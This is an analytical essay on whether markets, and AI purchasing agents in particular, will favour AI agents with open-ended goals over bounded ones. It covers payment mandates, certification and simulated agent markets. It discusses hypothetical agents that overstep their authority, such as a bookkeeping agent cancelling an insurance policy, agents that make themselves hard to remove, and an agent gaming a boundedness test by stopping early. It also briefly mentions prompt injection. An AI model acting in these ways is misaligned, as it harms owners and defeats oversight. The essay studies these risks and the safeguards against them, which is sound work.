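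Limits cost money to build, so developers could well drop them once buyers stopped paying for them. Agents without limits would then be cheaper, and a buyer that rewards low prices would be rewarding a trait associated with open-endedness. This is a reason to accept the fourth premise, but it does not show that the forecast would hold without that premise.

### What could make open-ended agents win

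Hendrycks's best argument for such a link is that constraints reduce an agent's options, and the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it does better when breaking the law is advantageous. Similarly, an agent allowed to keep looking for savings after it finishes the books can find some that an agent with a fixed stopping point will miss.

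The parallel is imperfect because a constraint restricts an agent's means, while boundedness restricts its ends, so an open-ended agent could still obey every law. In practice, it also lacks the useful option of stopping when further effort isn't worth the cost to its owner. If its goal counts only savings, it will keep spending the owner's money on computing time to find smaller and smaller ones. A purchasing agent that looks only at savings will prefer the open-ended agent, but one that looks at total cost may not.

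Selection can happen without any preference. Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so involved in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. Owners will more often keep the second. A purchasing agent that accounts for switching costs would reasonably make the same choice. An open-ended agent has more reason to make itself hard to remove because its work is never finished, but a badly designed bounded agent could be just as hard to replace.

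Müller and colleagues propose a link between cognitive ability and loss of control, which is also relevant to this premise, but only partly. AI buyers will surely reward ability, and a more able agent may be harder to control. But it can still have a limited goal, as in Drexler's example of a translation system that applies great intelligence to one sentence.

None of these links requires agents to be selfish. Ramsey and Tao (2026) make a similar point in the title of their *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, cite them among those who warn that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulation, selection for low running costs produced agents that gave mostly wrong answers, although no agent was pursuing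 its own interest.

Ramsey and Tao's thesis bears on the fourth premise, the only one about which harmful traits selection favours. If selfishness isn't the source of the danger, Boudry and Friederich could be right that commercial selection won't breed selfish AI without refuting the forecast. The $38 bookkeeping agent gains nothing for itself by looking for more savings. It may sell because it looks for them on its owner's behalf.

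Boudry's remaining objection is that evolution in the wild might give AI systems drives of their own, but only after millions of rounds of selection. Agents with open-ended goals could become common much sooner, because developers can already build them by writing such a goal into the prompt, and selection would only have to spread them.

Selection by AI systems could also make open-ended agents rarer. A bounded agent, which stops when the job is done, uses less computing time, so its price may be lower. If that saving outweighs whatever an open-ended agent gains by carrying on, purchasing agents that choose only on price would spread bounded agents without any human preference guiding the choice.

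## The view that market rules decide what gets selected

How developers charge partly determines whether a low price goes with a limited goal. A developer that charges a flat $38 a job pays for any computing time its bookkeeping agent uses after the books are done, so it has a reason to make the agent stop. Under hourly billing, the developer earns more when the agent keeps working, and a purchasing agent that compares only hourly rates would not notice the extra hours.

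A third view is that rules like these matter more than whether the selector is human. Selectors can reward only what they can see, verify and pay for. An owner who knew only the two bookkeeping agents' prices and on-time rates would probably have hired the $38 agent too. A purchasing agent that also knew how often each one exceeded its authority might have hired the other.

### How rules shape the agents on sale

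Hadfield and Koh supply much of the material for this view, although they leave economists to work out how competition affects the design of agents. One of their examples is a company that sells pricing agents to rival shops. The company could win customers by supplying agents that together keep prices high. Every shop would profit and renew its subscription, whether its owner or an AI buyer made the decision. A law that made the supplier liable for price-fixing could change which pricing agents succeed without changing what any shop wants.

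In a model by the economists Ely and Szentes, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines more than replace themselves. If nobody can perfectly tell the mutants from machines that work properly, the mutants take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. The model is far more extreme than a market for bookkeeping agents, which don't build their own successors. But its bad outcome results from a failure to tell machines apart, so better information could prevent it even if nobody's preferences changed.

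*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should design markets for AI agents deliberately. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be planned or emerge on its own, and it can be more or less permeable, depending on how easily events inside and outside it affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect current trends to produce an unplanned and highly permeable one. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to supervise them in real time and must put safeguards in place beforehand. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading.

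One of their proposals is a currency that only agents use, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crisis among agents is less likely to spread. They imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. The one that gives way receives some of the currency from the other and can spend it on its user's later requests.

The details of such a currency could affect boundedness. If balances never expire, even a modest assistant has a reason to accumulate them, because it can always serve its user better by holding more. Having balances expire at the end of each month would remove most of that reason.

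### A payment protocol step by step

Payment is one area where detailed rules for agents already exist. Several rely on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or spend. Google launched the mandate-based Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, according to 葉's *跨系統AI時代來臨 科技巨頭力推A2UI與PAP開放標準* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that any agent might be an attacker, whereas ordinary payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. The designers think nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. They therefore require every check to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, and never in a language model.

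The protocol uses a checkout mandate to specify what the agent may buy and a payment mandate to specify how much it may pay and to whom. If the person will be away when the agent buys, they sign "open" mandates, which contain conditions. The agent later "closes" them by tying them to one specific purchase.

Suppose the owner in the bookkeeping example wants a month's work, 20 jobs, for no more than $850, and won't be there when the purchasing agent buys it. The purchase goes as follows:

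1. The purchasing agent drafts the conditions. It lists two acceptable bookkeeping agents and their sellers, a quantity of 20, and the $850 maximum.
2. The owner reads the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen then signs the open mandates, using either the owner's key or that of the company that provides the purchasing agent. The mandates name the purchasing agent's own key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
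3. The owner leaves. The purchasing agent picks one of the bookkeeping agents and fills a cart. The seller signs the cart, which fixes its contents and price, and the purchasing agent signs closed mandates for that cart.
4. The company that holds the owner's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures and compares the payment with the conditions. Sometimes the card network checks as well. If everything matches, the company releases a token that can pay for this purchase only.
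5. The seller checks that the cart is the one it signed and that it meets the conditions in the checkout mandate. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. Both issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the cart comes to $900, the check in step 4 fails and the company must refuse to release the token. The purchasing agent may try a different cart only after it receives the refusal. A checker must also refuse if it doesn't recognise a condition or can't tell whether the purchase meets it. In that case it can call the owner back to approve the purchase in person. For repeated payments, the owner can set a total budget, and the checker keeps a running sum. With a budget of $1,000 and $950 already spent, a payment of $60 fails.

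### A limit on a purchase is not a limit on a goal

At $38 a job the month's work costs $760, and at $40 it costs $800. Both bookkeeping agents meet the owner's conditions, so the mandate does not affect which one the purchasing agent hires. If the owner had set the maximum at $780, the mandate would have ruled out the $40 agent, which asks before going beyond its assigned work.

The conditions in a mandate cover the items, seller, price and timing of a purchase, but not what the purchased agent will do once it starts work. An agent with an open-ended goal is therefore as easy to buy under a mandate as one with a bounded goal.

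This also weakens the protection that mandates give. According to AP2, a mandate's conditions keep the worst effects of a bad choice "strictly bounded" even if an attacker has tricked the agent. That is roughly right for a pair of shoes, where the owner can lose no more than the price, but a bookkeeping agent bought for $760 can later make a $2,000 mistake.

The owner could give the bookkeeping agent its own mandate, with a small budget or none. This would limit its spending, but the mistake in the earlier example was cancelling an insurance policy, which isn't a payment. Mandates also don't yet extend down a chain of agents. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

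The specification does allow anyone to add a new kind of condition, as long as they give it a unique name, a data format and a checking procedure. An owner could then require, for example, that the purchasing agent hire only bookkeeping agents with a certificate of boundedness. Ordinary software could check the certificate at checkout, although it could not check boundedness itself. Because the seller checks conditions about the items, an independent tester would have to sign the certificate. The new condition would also spread slowly at first. Sellers that hadn't adopted it would have to treat it as failed, and their customers would have to approve the purchase in person or go without it.

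### What would make boundedness visible

A certificate or a reputation is useful only if a buyer can tell which agent it belongs to. Hadfield and Koh pointed out in 2025 that courts, credit agencies and licensing bodies rely on the legal identities of people and companies, and that AI agents had no such system. A registry could give each agent an identity and link it to a person or company. For boundedness, the registry would also have to record the agent's version, since a developer can change an agent's limits by editing one line of its prompt. Otherwise a developer could build a good record with a careful agent and then sell a different one under the same name. A developer could also rename a bad agent to escape its record.

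If agents had identities, buyers could share records of what each agent did. Hadfield and Koh warn that longer records are not always better, because buyers may crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories, making it hard for a new and better-bounded agent to get started. They also ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist for ever.

A certifier would test agents before they go on sale. Hadfield and Koh suggest a digital version of occupational licensing, which would require agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure to have had particular training. Regulators might also allow some agents to trade only on approved platforms. But customers can download and modify some models, so a model's certificate wouldn't necessarily hold for an agent that someone has built on it.

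Whatever the institution, somebody has to measure boundedness rather than rely on developers' descriptions, because developers can make false claims in the listings that agents read. *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, argues that standards become useful once they turn broad objectives into technical requirements, common tests and evidence. "Has limited goals" is a broad objective, and two measurements would bring it closer to a requirement.

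One measure is how many times per thousand jobs the agent acts outside its assigned task. This requires an agreed definition of the task, because one owner may consider searching for savings part of bookkeeping and another may not.

The other is whether the agent stops. A tester could give it the same set of accounts to complete with $1, $10 and $100 of computing time. If its goal is bounded, its spending should level off once the accounts are complete. An agent that spends its whole allowance, however large, probably has an open-ended goal. This test closely matches the definition of a bounded goal, but an agent that recognises the test could stop early on purpose, so a tester would want to compare the results with the agent's computing bills at work.

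One firm has too few records to distinguish an agent that makes a serious mistake once in 500 jobs from one that does so once in 1,000. A certifier would need about 17,000 jobs. Over that many, the worse agent makes 34 serious mistakes on average and the better one 17, so a certifier that rejects every agent with 25 or more will misjudge either kind less than 5% of the time. A thousand firms like the one in the example could supply the jobs in under a month, but the result would describe only that version of the agent, so a developer that releases a new version every few weeks would always be selling an agent with a short record.

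### A simulated market in which agents hire agents

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested what happens to a market of AI agents when its rules change. The market had 25 agents, five built on each of five mostly small, cheap models. In each round, every agent received tasks from its principal and had to hire another agent to do them. The others submitted sealed bids, each with a price and a proposed approach. The hiring agent chose a winner, taking reputation into account, and inspected the finished work. It then decided how much to pay, from half of the winning bid to all of it.

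The tasks, such as editing documents and querying data, came from existing benchmarks, so the researchers could score the work objectively. The hiring agents didn't see these scores. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest, with the same model and skills. The researchers' rules therefore selected for wealth, regardless of what any agent preferred. The researchers did ten runs of 24 rounds under each set of rules.

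Hiring agents recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but judged anything in between poorly. Among tasks that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Hiring agents also underpaid for 14% of objectively adequate work. Agents that paid more fully tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Reputation may explain this, though better models might also have both paid more fairly and earned more. Nobody measured boundedness, but agents that misjudged finished work would probably do worse at judging a trait that rarely shows in the work.

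Liu and colleagues tested whether a market still produces good work when agents can't expect to stay long. In one variant, the market removed three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate, and both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell severely. This suggests that such a market may not produce good work, but they describe the variant as a compound stress test, so it doesn't isolate the cause. Very long careers may also have drawbacks. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical model in which participants can falsify their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if participants are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if their careers are of medium length.

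In another variant, agents could see which model family they were dealing with. They came to prefer their own family, and trade between families dropped sharply, the largest effect of any rule change. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as the researchers had expected. The information available to selectors clearly affects their choices, then, but they may use it in ways that help nobody. A purchasing agent that could see both a bookkeeping agent's boundedness certificate and its model family might base its choice on the family.

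Instructions had weaker effects than rules. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce unfair payments. This supports the view that market rules matter more than the character of the participants. *Diagon* had no human selectors, so it doesn't show that rules also matter more than whether the selector is human. Testing that would take an experiment in which people and AI buyers choose among the same agents with the same information.

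### Who writes the rules

The main objection to this view is that the companies that write the rules have their own interests. Payment firms lose money on fraud and disputes, so they want proof that an owner authorised a purchase. But they collect their fee whether or not the bookkeeping agent later stops when it should. Platforms also want to keep rivals out. Parekh (2026), in *‘Dogs and Cats Living Together’ in AI*, reported in September that Amazon had shut out Meta's shopping agent. A platform could present such a ban as a safety rule whatever its motive. Even under a common protocol, the checkers may not be independent, since AP2 allows one company to play several or all of the roles in a purchase.

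Sellers can also switch markets. A developer whose agent fails one market's boundedness test can offer it in a market without one, probably at a lower price. Mandates are also optional under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping that works with AP2, because they apply only if both the business and the platform support them. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

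Defenders of the view can reply that sellers gain little by moving to a looser market unless buyers follow. An owner can tell a purchasing agent to buy only where certificates apply, and a seller that stops following a card network's rules loses everyone who pays by card. The card industry already holds competing firms to common tests. EMVCo, the technical body that manages card payment specifications, recognises testing laboratories and approves products such as payment terminals. Rival firms accept this because a card that works in only a few shops is worth little.

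This reply is convincing for spending limits, because payment firms lose money if the checks fail. For limits on goals, the rule-makers would need another reason to care, such as liability. If platforms had to cover part of every $2,000 mistake by an agent they had listed, they would soon want to know which agents overstep. But Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor control, which describes many of the mistakes an agent might make. They expect new liability rules will be necessary.

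Coordination is another difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues say that the permeability of an agent economy results from everyone's choices and that no single company controls it. The same is probably true of boundedness tests. A platform that introduces one alone risks losing sellers to its competitors, even if all the platforms would be better off with the test.

### Common protocols by November 2026

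AI companies have shown they can coordinate, though mostly on how to connect agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to link AI systems to data and tools, and it now has more than 10,000 public servers, as 葉 reports. In 2025 Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different vendors pass work to each other. For example, a customer-service agent in one company's software can hand a case to an agent in another's.

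In October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba gave projects to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts open standards and tools for agents (Vaughan-Nichols, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, 2026). The four additions, which brought the foundation's total to ten projects, cover reusable instructions for agents, a common interface to different companies' models, training environments, and isolated spaces for running tasks (EconoTimes, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives*, 2026). Isolated spaces bear somewhat on boundedness because they limit what an agent can reach, whatever its goal.

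Payment standards are also converging. Work on AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. EMVCo has published a draft framework that would let the parties to a card payment see what a consumer authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). On November 22, PYMNTS said that rival AI companies were reportedly developing protocols together so that their agents could communicate (*AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026).

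The Personal Agent Protocol is the proposal closest to a limit on agents' behaviour. It sets out how a personal agent proves its identity to an outside website and gets permission to act there. Meta and the startup Sierra released a first draft in October, and Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are among the other companies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Christopher Daden, chief AI officer at Criteria Corp, called the protocol the first specific mechanism for establishing who assigned an agent and what it may do (葉).

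If insurers adopted something similar for business customers, they could refuse to cancel a policy unless the bookkeeping agent had the owner's permission. That would prevent the $2,000 mistake in the example, but the agent would still look for savings wherever it didn't need permission.

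## How much choosing AI agents do now, and what is forecast

The forecast's first premise is that AI systems make a large share of the choices among agents. This depends on how often agents choose other agents, models or software services, but there is much less evidence about that than about agents buying ordinary goods, which most published figures cover. A personal agent that orders running shoes affects which shoes sell, but it puts no selection pressure on AI agents, and a person chose that agent. These purchases do show how readily people hand over decisions.

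### Personal agents buying ordinary goods

The 2026 holiday season was the first for Muse, a free personal agent that can shop, which Meta introduced that September. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. That equals about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same days of 2025. Stripe's head of economic research called agents "a three-month-old technology" and said the people who use them seem to come back.

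Stripe doesn't handle all agent payments, but it probably handles many. Yang reported in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe had taken the lead in handling payments for Muse and another assistant, Instinct. Even if agents spent ten times as much as Stripe recorded, the total would be little more than 1% of the $15.6 billion in online sales that Adobe counted on Cyber Monday (Revell, *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B*, 2026).

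Agent orders have nonetheless grown quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders in Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. The ratio is this large mainly because agents placed so few orders in 2025. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week to November 29, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Forter sells fraud prevention to online stores, so it benefits if those stores think agents matter.

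Forter counts only orders that an agent placed. Other companies also count shoppers who clicked through from an AI assistant, or any purchase in which AI played a part, which produces much larger numbers. In one survey, 69% of US consumers planned to use AI while shopping this season, mostly to find deals, compare prices and summarise promotions (EMARKETER, *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI*, 2026). Someone who asks an assistant to compare prices and then picks a television still makes the choice. The software company commercetools said that traffic from shopping agents on its platform quadrupled in a month (Lagonsin, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, 2026), but traffic is also a poor measure of purchases because an agent may visit fifty shops to buy one thing.

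How much the shopper sees depends on the agent. ChatGPT uses a commerce protocol that lets people complete a purchase within a conversation, so they can see what they are buying. Muse, Grok and Instinct use a shop's ordinary web pages, where they fill in the forms and pay as a person would. Forter doesn't report how often users of these three agents approved the choice first. Orders placed through ordinary web pages rose from 15% of agent orders in early September to 80% in late November. This counts against the view that market rules decide what gets selected, because rules written into a commerce protocol now apply to only one agent order in five.

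Meta hopes to cover Muse's running costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes. That gives the company a reason to prefer an agent that keeps finding things to buy, even if users would prefer it to stop looking.

### What people set in advance

Payment companies have built products that let a person set limits beforehand instead of approving each purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets agents such as Muse buy from retailers and pay some government charges, such as parking tickets. In October 2026 the company promoted another tool, "Pay for Machines", with a video in which a granola bar maker gives her agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign (Roberts, *AI agents are shopping like never before*, 2026). The agent pays for the advertising space and gets images, music and a script. Some suppliers of these materials could be AI services, in which case the agent would also be choosing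 among AI systems.

Competing products differ in what the person controls. Cloudflare's Wallets, launched in August, let a company give each agent a spending limit and a list of approved merchants (葉, *AI代理耗費五千萬美元加密貨幣 交易責任歸屬難題浮現*, 2026). Amazon Web Services offers budget and time limits (EconoTimes, *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps*, 2026). Under the Machine Payments Protocol, developed by Stripe and the payments company Tempo, an agent authorises a maximum once and then makes many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each (Dune).

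A list of approved merchants keeps a person partly in charge of selection, because the agent can buy only from suppliers that someone has already accepted. A budget caps the granola maker's loss on the purchases at $400 but lets the agent buy from any supplier in the market.

### Coding agents choosing software

Coding agents, which write and edit software, are the clearest case of AI systems choosing products in place of developers. If a developer asks for a database without naming one, the agent may pick a product, install it, connect it and save the result to the project. Amplifying, which studies what AI systems choose, observed this in February 2026, when it gave the coding agent Claude Code 2,430 requests that named no tools. The developer can still reject the choice when reviewing the code, but by then replacing the product takes work.

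In a larger test, a company called Armature let three coding agents choose outside services in about 17,000 sessions on 75 software projects. Given the same task, the agents chose different vendors more than half the time (Enterprise DNA). This is mildly reassuring about shared blind spots, since agents that disagree about vendors are less likely to push the whole market the same way. However, they could choose different brands and still all overlook limits on goals.

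Both studies had the agent choose by design, so they don't show how often developers leave the choice to an agent at work. As Pinggy points out, Armature has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps vendors get picked by coding agents. Its business suggests that some vendors already treat these agents as selectors.

Databricks, a data company that bought the database provider Neon, reports that AI agents created 0.1% of new Neon databases in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025 (SaaStr, *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks’ State of AI Agents 2026*). It had already given a figure of over 80% when it agreed to buy Neon in May 2025 (Deccan Chronicle, *Databricks Agrees to Acquire Neon*), so the share had apparently levelled off.

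The 80% figure doesn't measure how often agents decide which database to buy. An agent that creates a database on Neon may be using an account that a person opened months earlier. Agents also create many temporary copies for testing, including 97% of testing and development environments (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One person's decision to use Neon could therefore lead agents to create hundreds of databases.

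A database isn't an AI agent either, but a developer could just as easily ask for "a customer-service agent", and the coding agent would probably choose one in the same way.

### Orchestrators and procurement agents

The available figures on orchestrators show only that people are using more systems in which several agents work together. Databricks reported that the use of multi-agent workflows on its platform grew 327% in four months, to more than four times its starting level, a figure SaaStr also cites.

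One developer may have named the agent for every step, so the orchestrator selects nothing. Another may list five models and let the orchestrator choose the cheapest one that can do each task. A third may let the orchestrator search a public directory, and the developer may see only the finished work. The 327% could include any mixture of these cases, and an AI system makes the whole choice only in the third.

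Procurement agents would matter more to the premise than personal shoppers do, because businesses buy software as well as physical goods. House (2026) argues in *Everyone is fighting over the wrong part of agentic commerce* that AI agents will transform business procurement before consumer shopping. There are few public figures on how much software these agents buy or how often a manager approves the purchase, so the purchasing agent in the bookkeeping example, which hires another agent without consulting the owner, may still be unusual.

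### Agents paying for models

Some agents pay other AI systems for help, often through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. An agent requests a service, receives a price, and signs a payment, usually in a digital token pegged to the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger. The developer puts money in the agent's wallet beforehand, and nobody approves individual payments.

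By the third quarter of 2026, Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, had carried more than 138 million x402 payments, over 87% of them for less than 10 cents. These figures come from the analytics firm Chainalysis, as cited in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The largest category was payments for running AI models, according to *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (FintecDaily, 2026). For example, an agent that gets stuck can pay to have a more capable model solve the problem.

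Most of these payments were probably not real purchases. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They checked whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets it came from:

- In 21% of payments, it provably did not. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in one campaign, and all three stopped within the same two seconds.
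- Another 64% moved between linked wallets, most of which had received their money from the same source. Some of this may be a company's internal bookkeeping.
- The remaining 15% reached someone outside any group that Ling and colleagues could identify.

Facilitators pay the transaction fees, so anyone can inflate the count at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues put independent spending between $188,000, the amount that reached services in a public catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount not proved fictitious.

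An independent payment can still come from a simple script. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to separate scripts from agents for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain monitoring. Hodge removed suspicious flows from $52.7 million on three blockchains, leaving $25.6 million. Over 16 months, roughly $1.9 million of that (7.5%) passed the looser test for an agent, which required small payments of varying size. Roughly $154,000 (0.6%) passed the stricter test, which also required activity over several months and either a public registration or payments to more than one seller.

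Hodge acknowledges that these tests may miss agents that keep paying one service. That matters little here, because an agent that always pays the same model isn't choosing among models.

x402 also seems to have shrunk. Volume fell 93% in 2026, according to Adams's *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (2026), published in September. Chainalysis's figure hides this because it is a running total, which can never go down. If its count is comparable with that of Ling and colleagues, Base added little more than a million payments over the summer, after averaging almost half a million a day.

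### Forecasts and how they have done

In November 2026 Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, predicted $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales during Cyber Week (The Agile Brand Guide, *Salesforce Data*, 2026). That is nearly 3,800 times what Stripe recorded in agent orders. Salesforce covered far more retailers, but the gap is mainly because it was predicting purchases that agents would influence, about one in five of the total (Dynamic Business, *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*), rather than purchases that agents would make.

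Salesforce reported after the event that one in five shoppers had started their Cyber Week shopping with AI (The Agile Brand Guide, *The First Agentic Holiday Season*, 2026). This figure and the forecast measure different things, since a shopper who starts with AI may buy something it never mentioned. The figure therefore doesn't confirm the forecast, and neither one shows who made the final choice.

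Bain & Company, a consultancy with retail clients, expects agents to handle 15% to 25% of US e-commerce by 2030, as 葉 also reports. If agents' current share is about 0.05%, as Stripe's figures suggest, it would have to grow just over fourfold each year to reach 15% in four years, and nearly fivefold to reach 25%. Forter's 197-fold rise makes this conceivable, though no product keeps growing as fast as it did in its first few months.

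Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, calls the arrival of personal agents "a bit of a turning point". Mastercard would gain from more card payments, and Lambert gave no figure that could be checked against later data. Investors put $515 million this year into four startups that build internet services for agents. One of them, Exa, handles 2 billion requests a month (PYMNTS, *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet*, 2026). That volume shows that agents use the service heavily, but not whether agents or developers chose it.

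None of these forecasts covers agents choosing other agents. This could spread faster than agents shopping for consumers, since people generally enjoy comparing bookkeeping software much less than shopping for clothes. It could also spread more slowly, because owners have more to lose from a bad choice.

### What would show that AI systems had become the main selectors

A useful figure would be the share of firms' contracts for AI agents that are renewed with no human review, by an AI system that compares the alternatives and is able to cancel. Automatic renewal alone wouldn't count, because software subscriptions have long continued until somebody cancels them.

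The share of choices made by AI agents also depends on whether one counts contracts or money. Suppose an AI buyer renews 90 agent subscriptions at $10 each without review, and a manager reviews and renews another ten at $5,000 each. The AI buyer makes 90% of the choices but controls less than 2% of the spending, so developers will probably respond more to the manager.

For orchestrators, the equivalent figure is the share of tasks they give to agents that no person had named or put on a list. Firms could also report how often an AI buyer adds a supplier to the approved list by itself. Once it can do that, people no longer decide the shortlist or the final choice.

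Where people still approve each choice, the approval may be a formality. A firm could test this by occasionally including a candidate that clearly does not meet the requirements and checking whether the manager rejects it.

Changes to the agents would provide the most direct evidence of whether agents or people are choosing. Suppose a company updates a popular coding agent, and the new version favours a different model provider. If that provider then gains customers even though its price, its quality and developers' stated preferences haven't changed, the coding agent is choosing the provider. If sales barely move, people are probably still making the choice.

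## What AI buyers reward when they choose

A purchasing agent that chooses alone might not choose what its owner would. The forecast of open-ended agents assumes that AI selectors give little or no weight of their own to whether an agent is bounded. Nobody seems to have measured that weight directly, but several experiments show what AI buyers respond to when they choose products, tools and other models.

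An AI buyer can respond to a trait of the product, such as how often a bookkeeping agent finishes on time, or to its presentation, such as the wording of a listing or its place on the page. Developers have to build more punctual agents if buyers reward punctuality, but they can satisfy a preference for top listings without changing their agents.

### Shopping agents and ordinary products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online shop to separate these influences. An AI buyer saw eight products in two rows of four and had to pick a good one for a typical person. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers ran 500 scenarios per category, in which they shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned badges at random.

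They then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives each product a score, which adds up the effects of its features, and turns the scores into probabilities:

chance of choosing a product = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all eight products

A feature that adds *b* to a product's score multiplies the odds that the model picks it by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the platform's "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product that the model picks 10% of the time without the badge has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, so the model picks the product about 24% of the time.

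Each row of the table starts from the same 10% and gives the new figure after one change. The position and price rows follow from the published coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
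| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

All three models preferred lower prices and higher ratings, as a sensible shopper would. The row a product appeared in is only a matter of presentation, but for two of the models it mattered more than anything else in the table, except arguably a very large price cut. A seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing customers.

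If Claude Sonnet 4 weighed bookkeeping agents as it weighed these products, it would choose a $40 agent over an otherwise identical $38 agent 48% of the time when neither had a better position on the page. That would rise to 76% if the $40 agent were in the top row and the $38 agent were below it. An agent that asks before exceeding its remit could therefore be chosen because of its position rather than because it asks.

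AI buyers often failed to choose a product that was only slightly better than its rivals. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 15% of the time. Larger differences in rating led to far fewer mistakes.

Sellers could also sell more by changing only a product's description. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description and told it not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one added almost 24 points.

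These preferences differ between models and can change with a new release. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Selection changes how developers build agents only if it favours the same traits for long enough, so a preference that disappears with the next release probably has little lasting effect. The models in this experiment are more than a year old.

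Instructions changed some preferences more easily than others. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Adding an instruction to put price first made them more sensitive to price and weakened the badge's effect. A stated preference for limits might work the same way, if the listings included information about them.

### When buyers can ask questions

A mock shop shows everything at once, but a purchasing agent can also question sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for restaurants and building contractors, with AI agents on both sides. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one. The purchase met the customer's need only if it covered every item and amenity the customer wanted.

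All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Speed is a real trait of the seller's agent, but the customers had asked for food and music, not quick replies. A bookkeeping agent that checks a detail with its principal before quoting a price could lose to one that quotes immediately.

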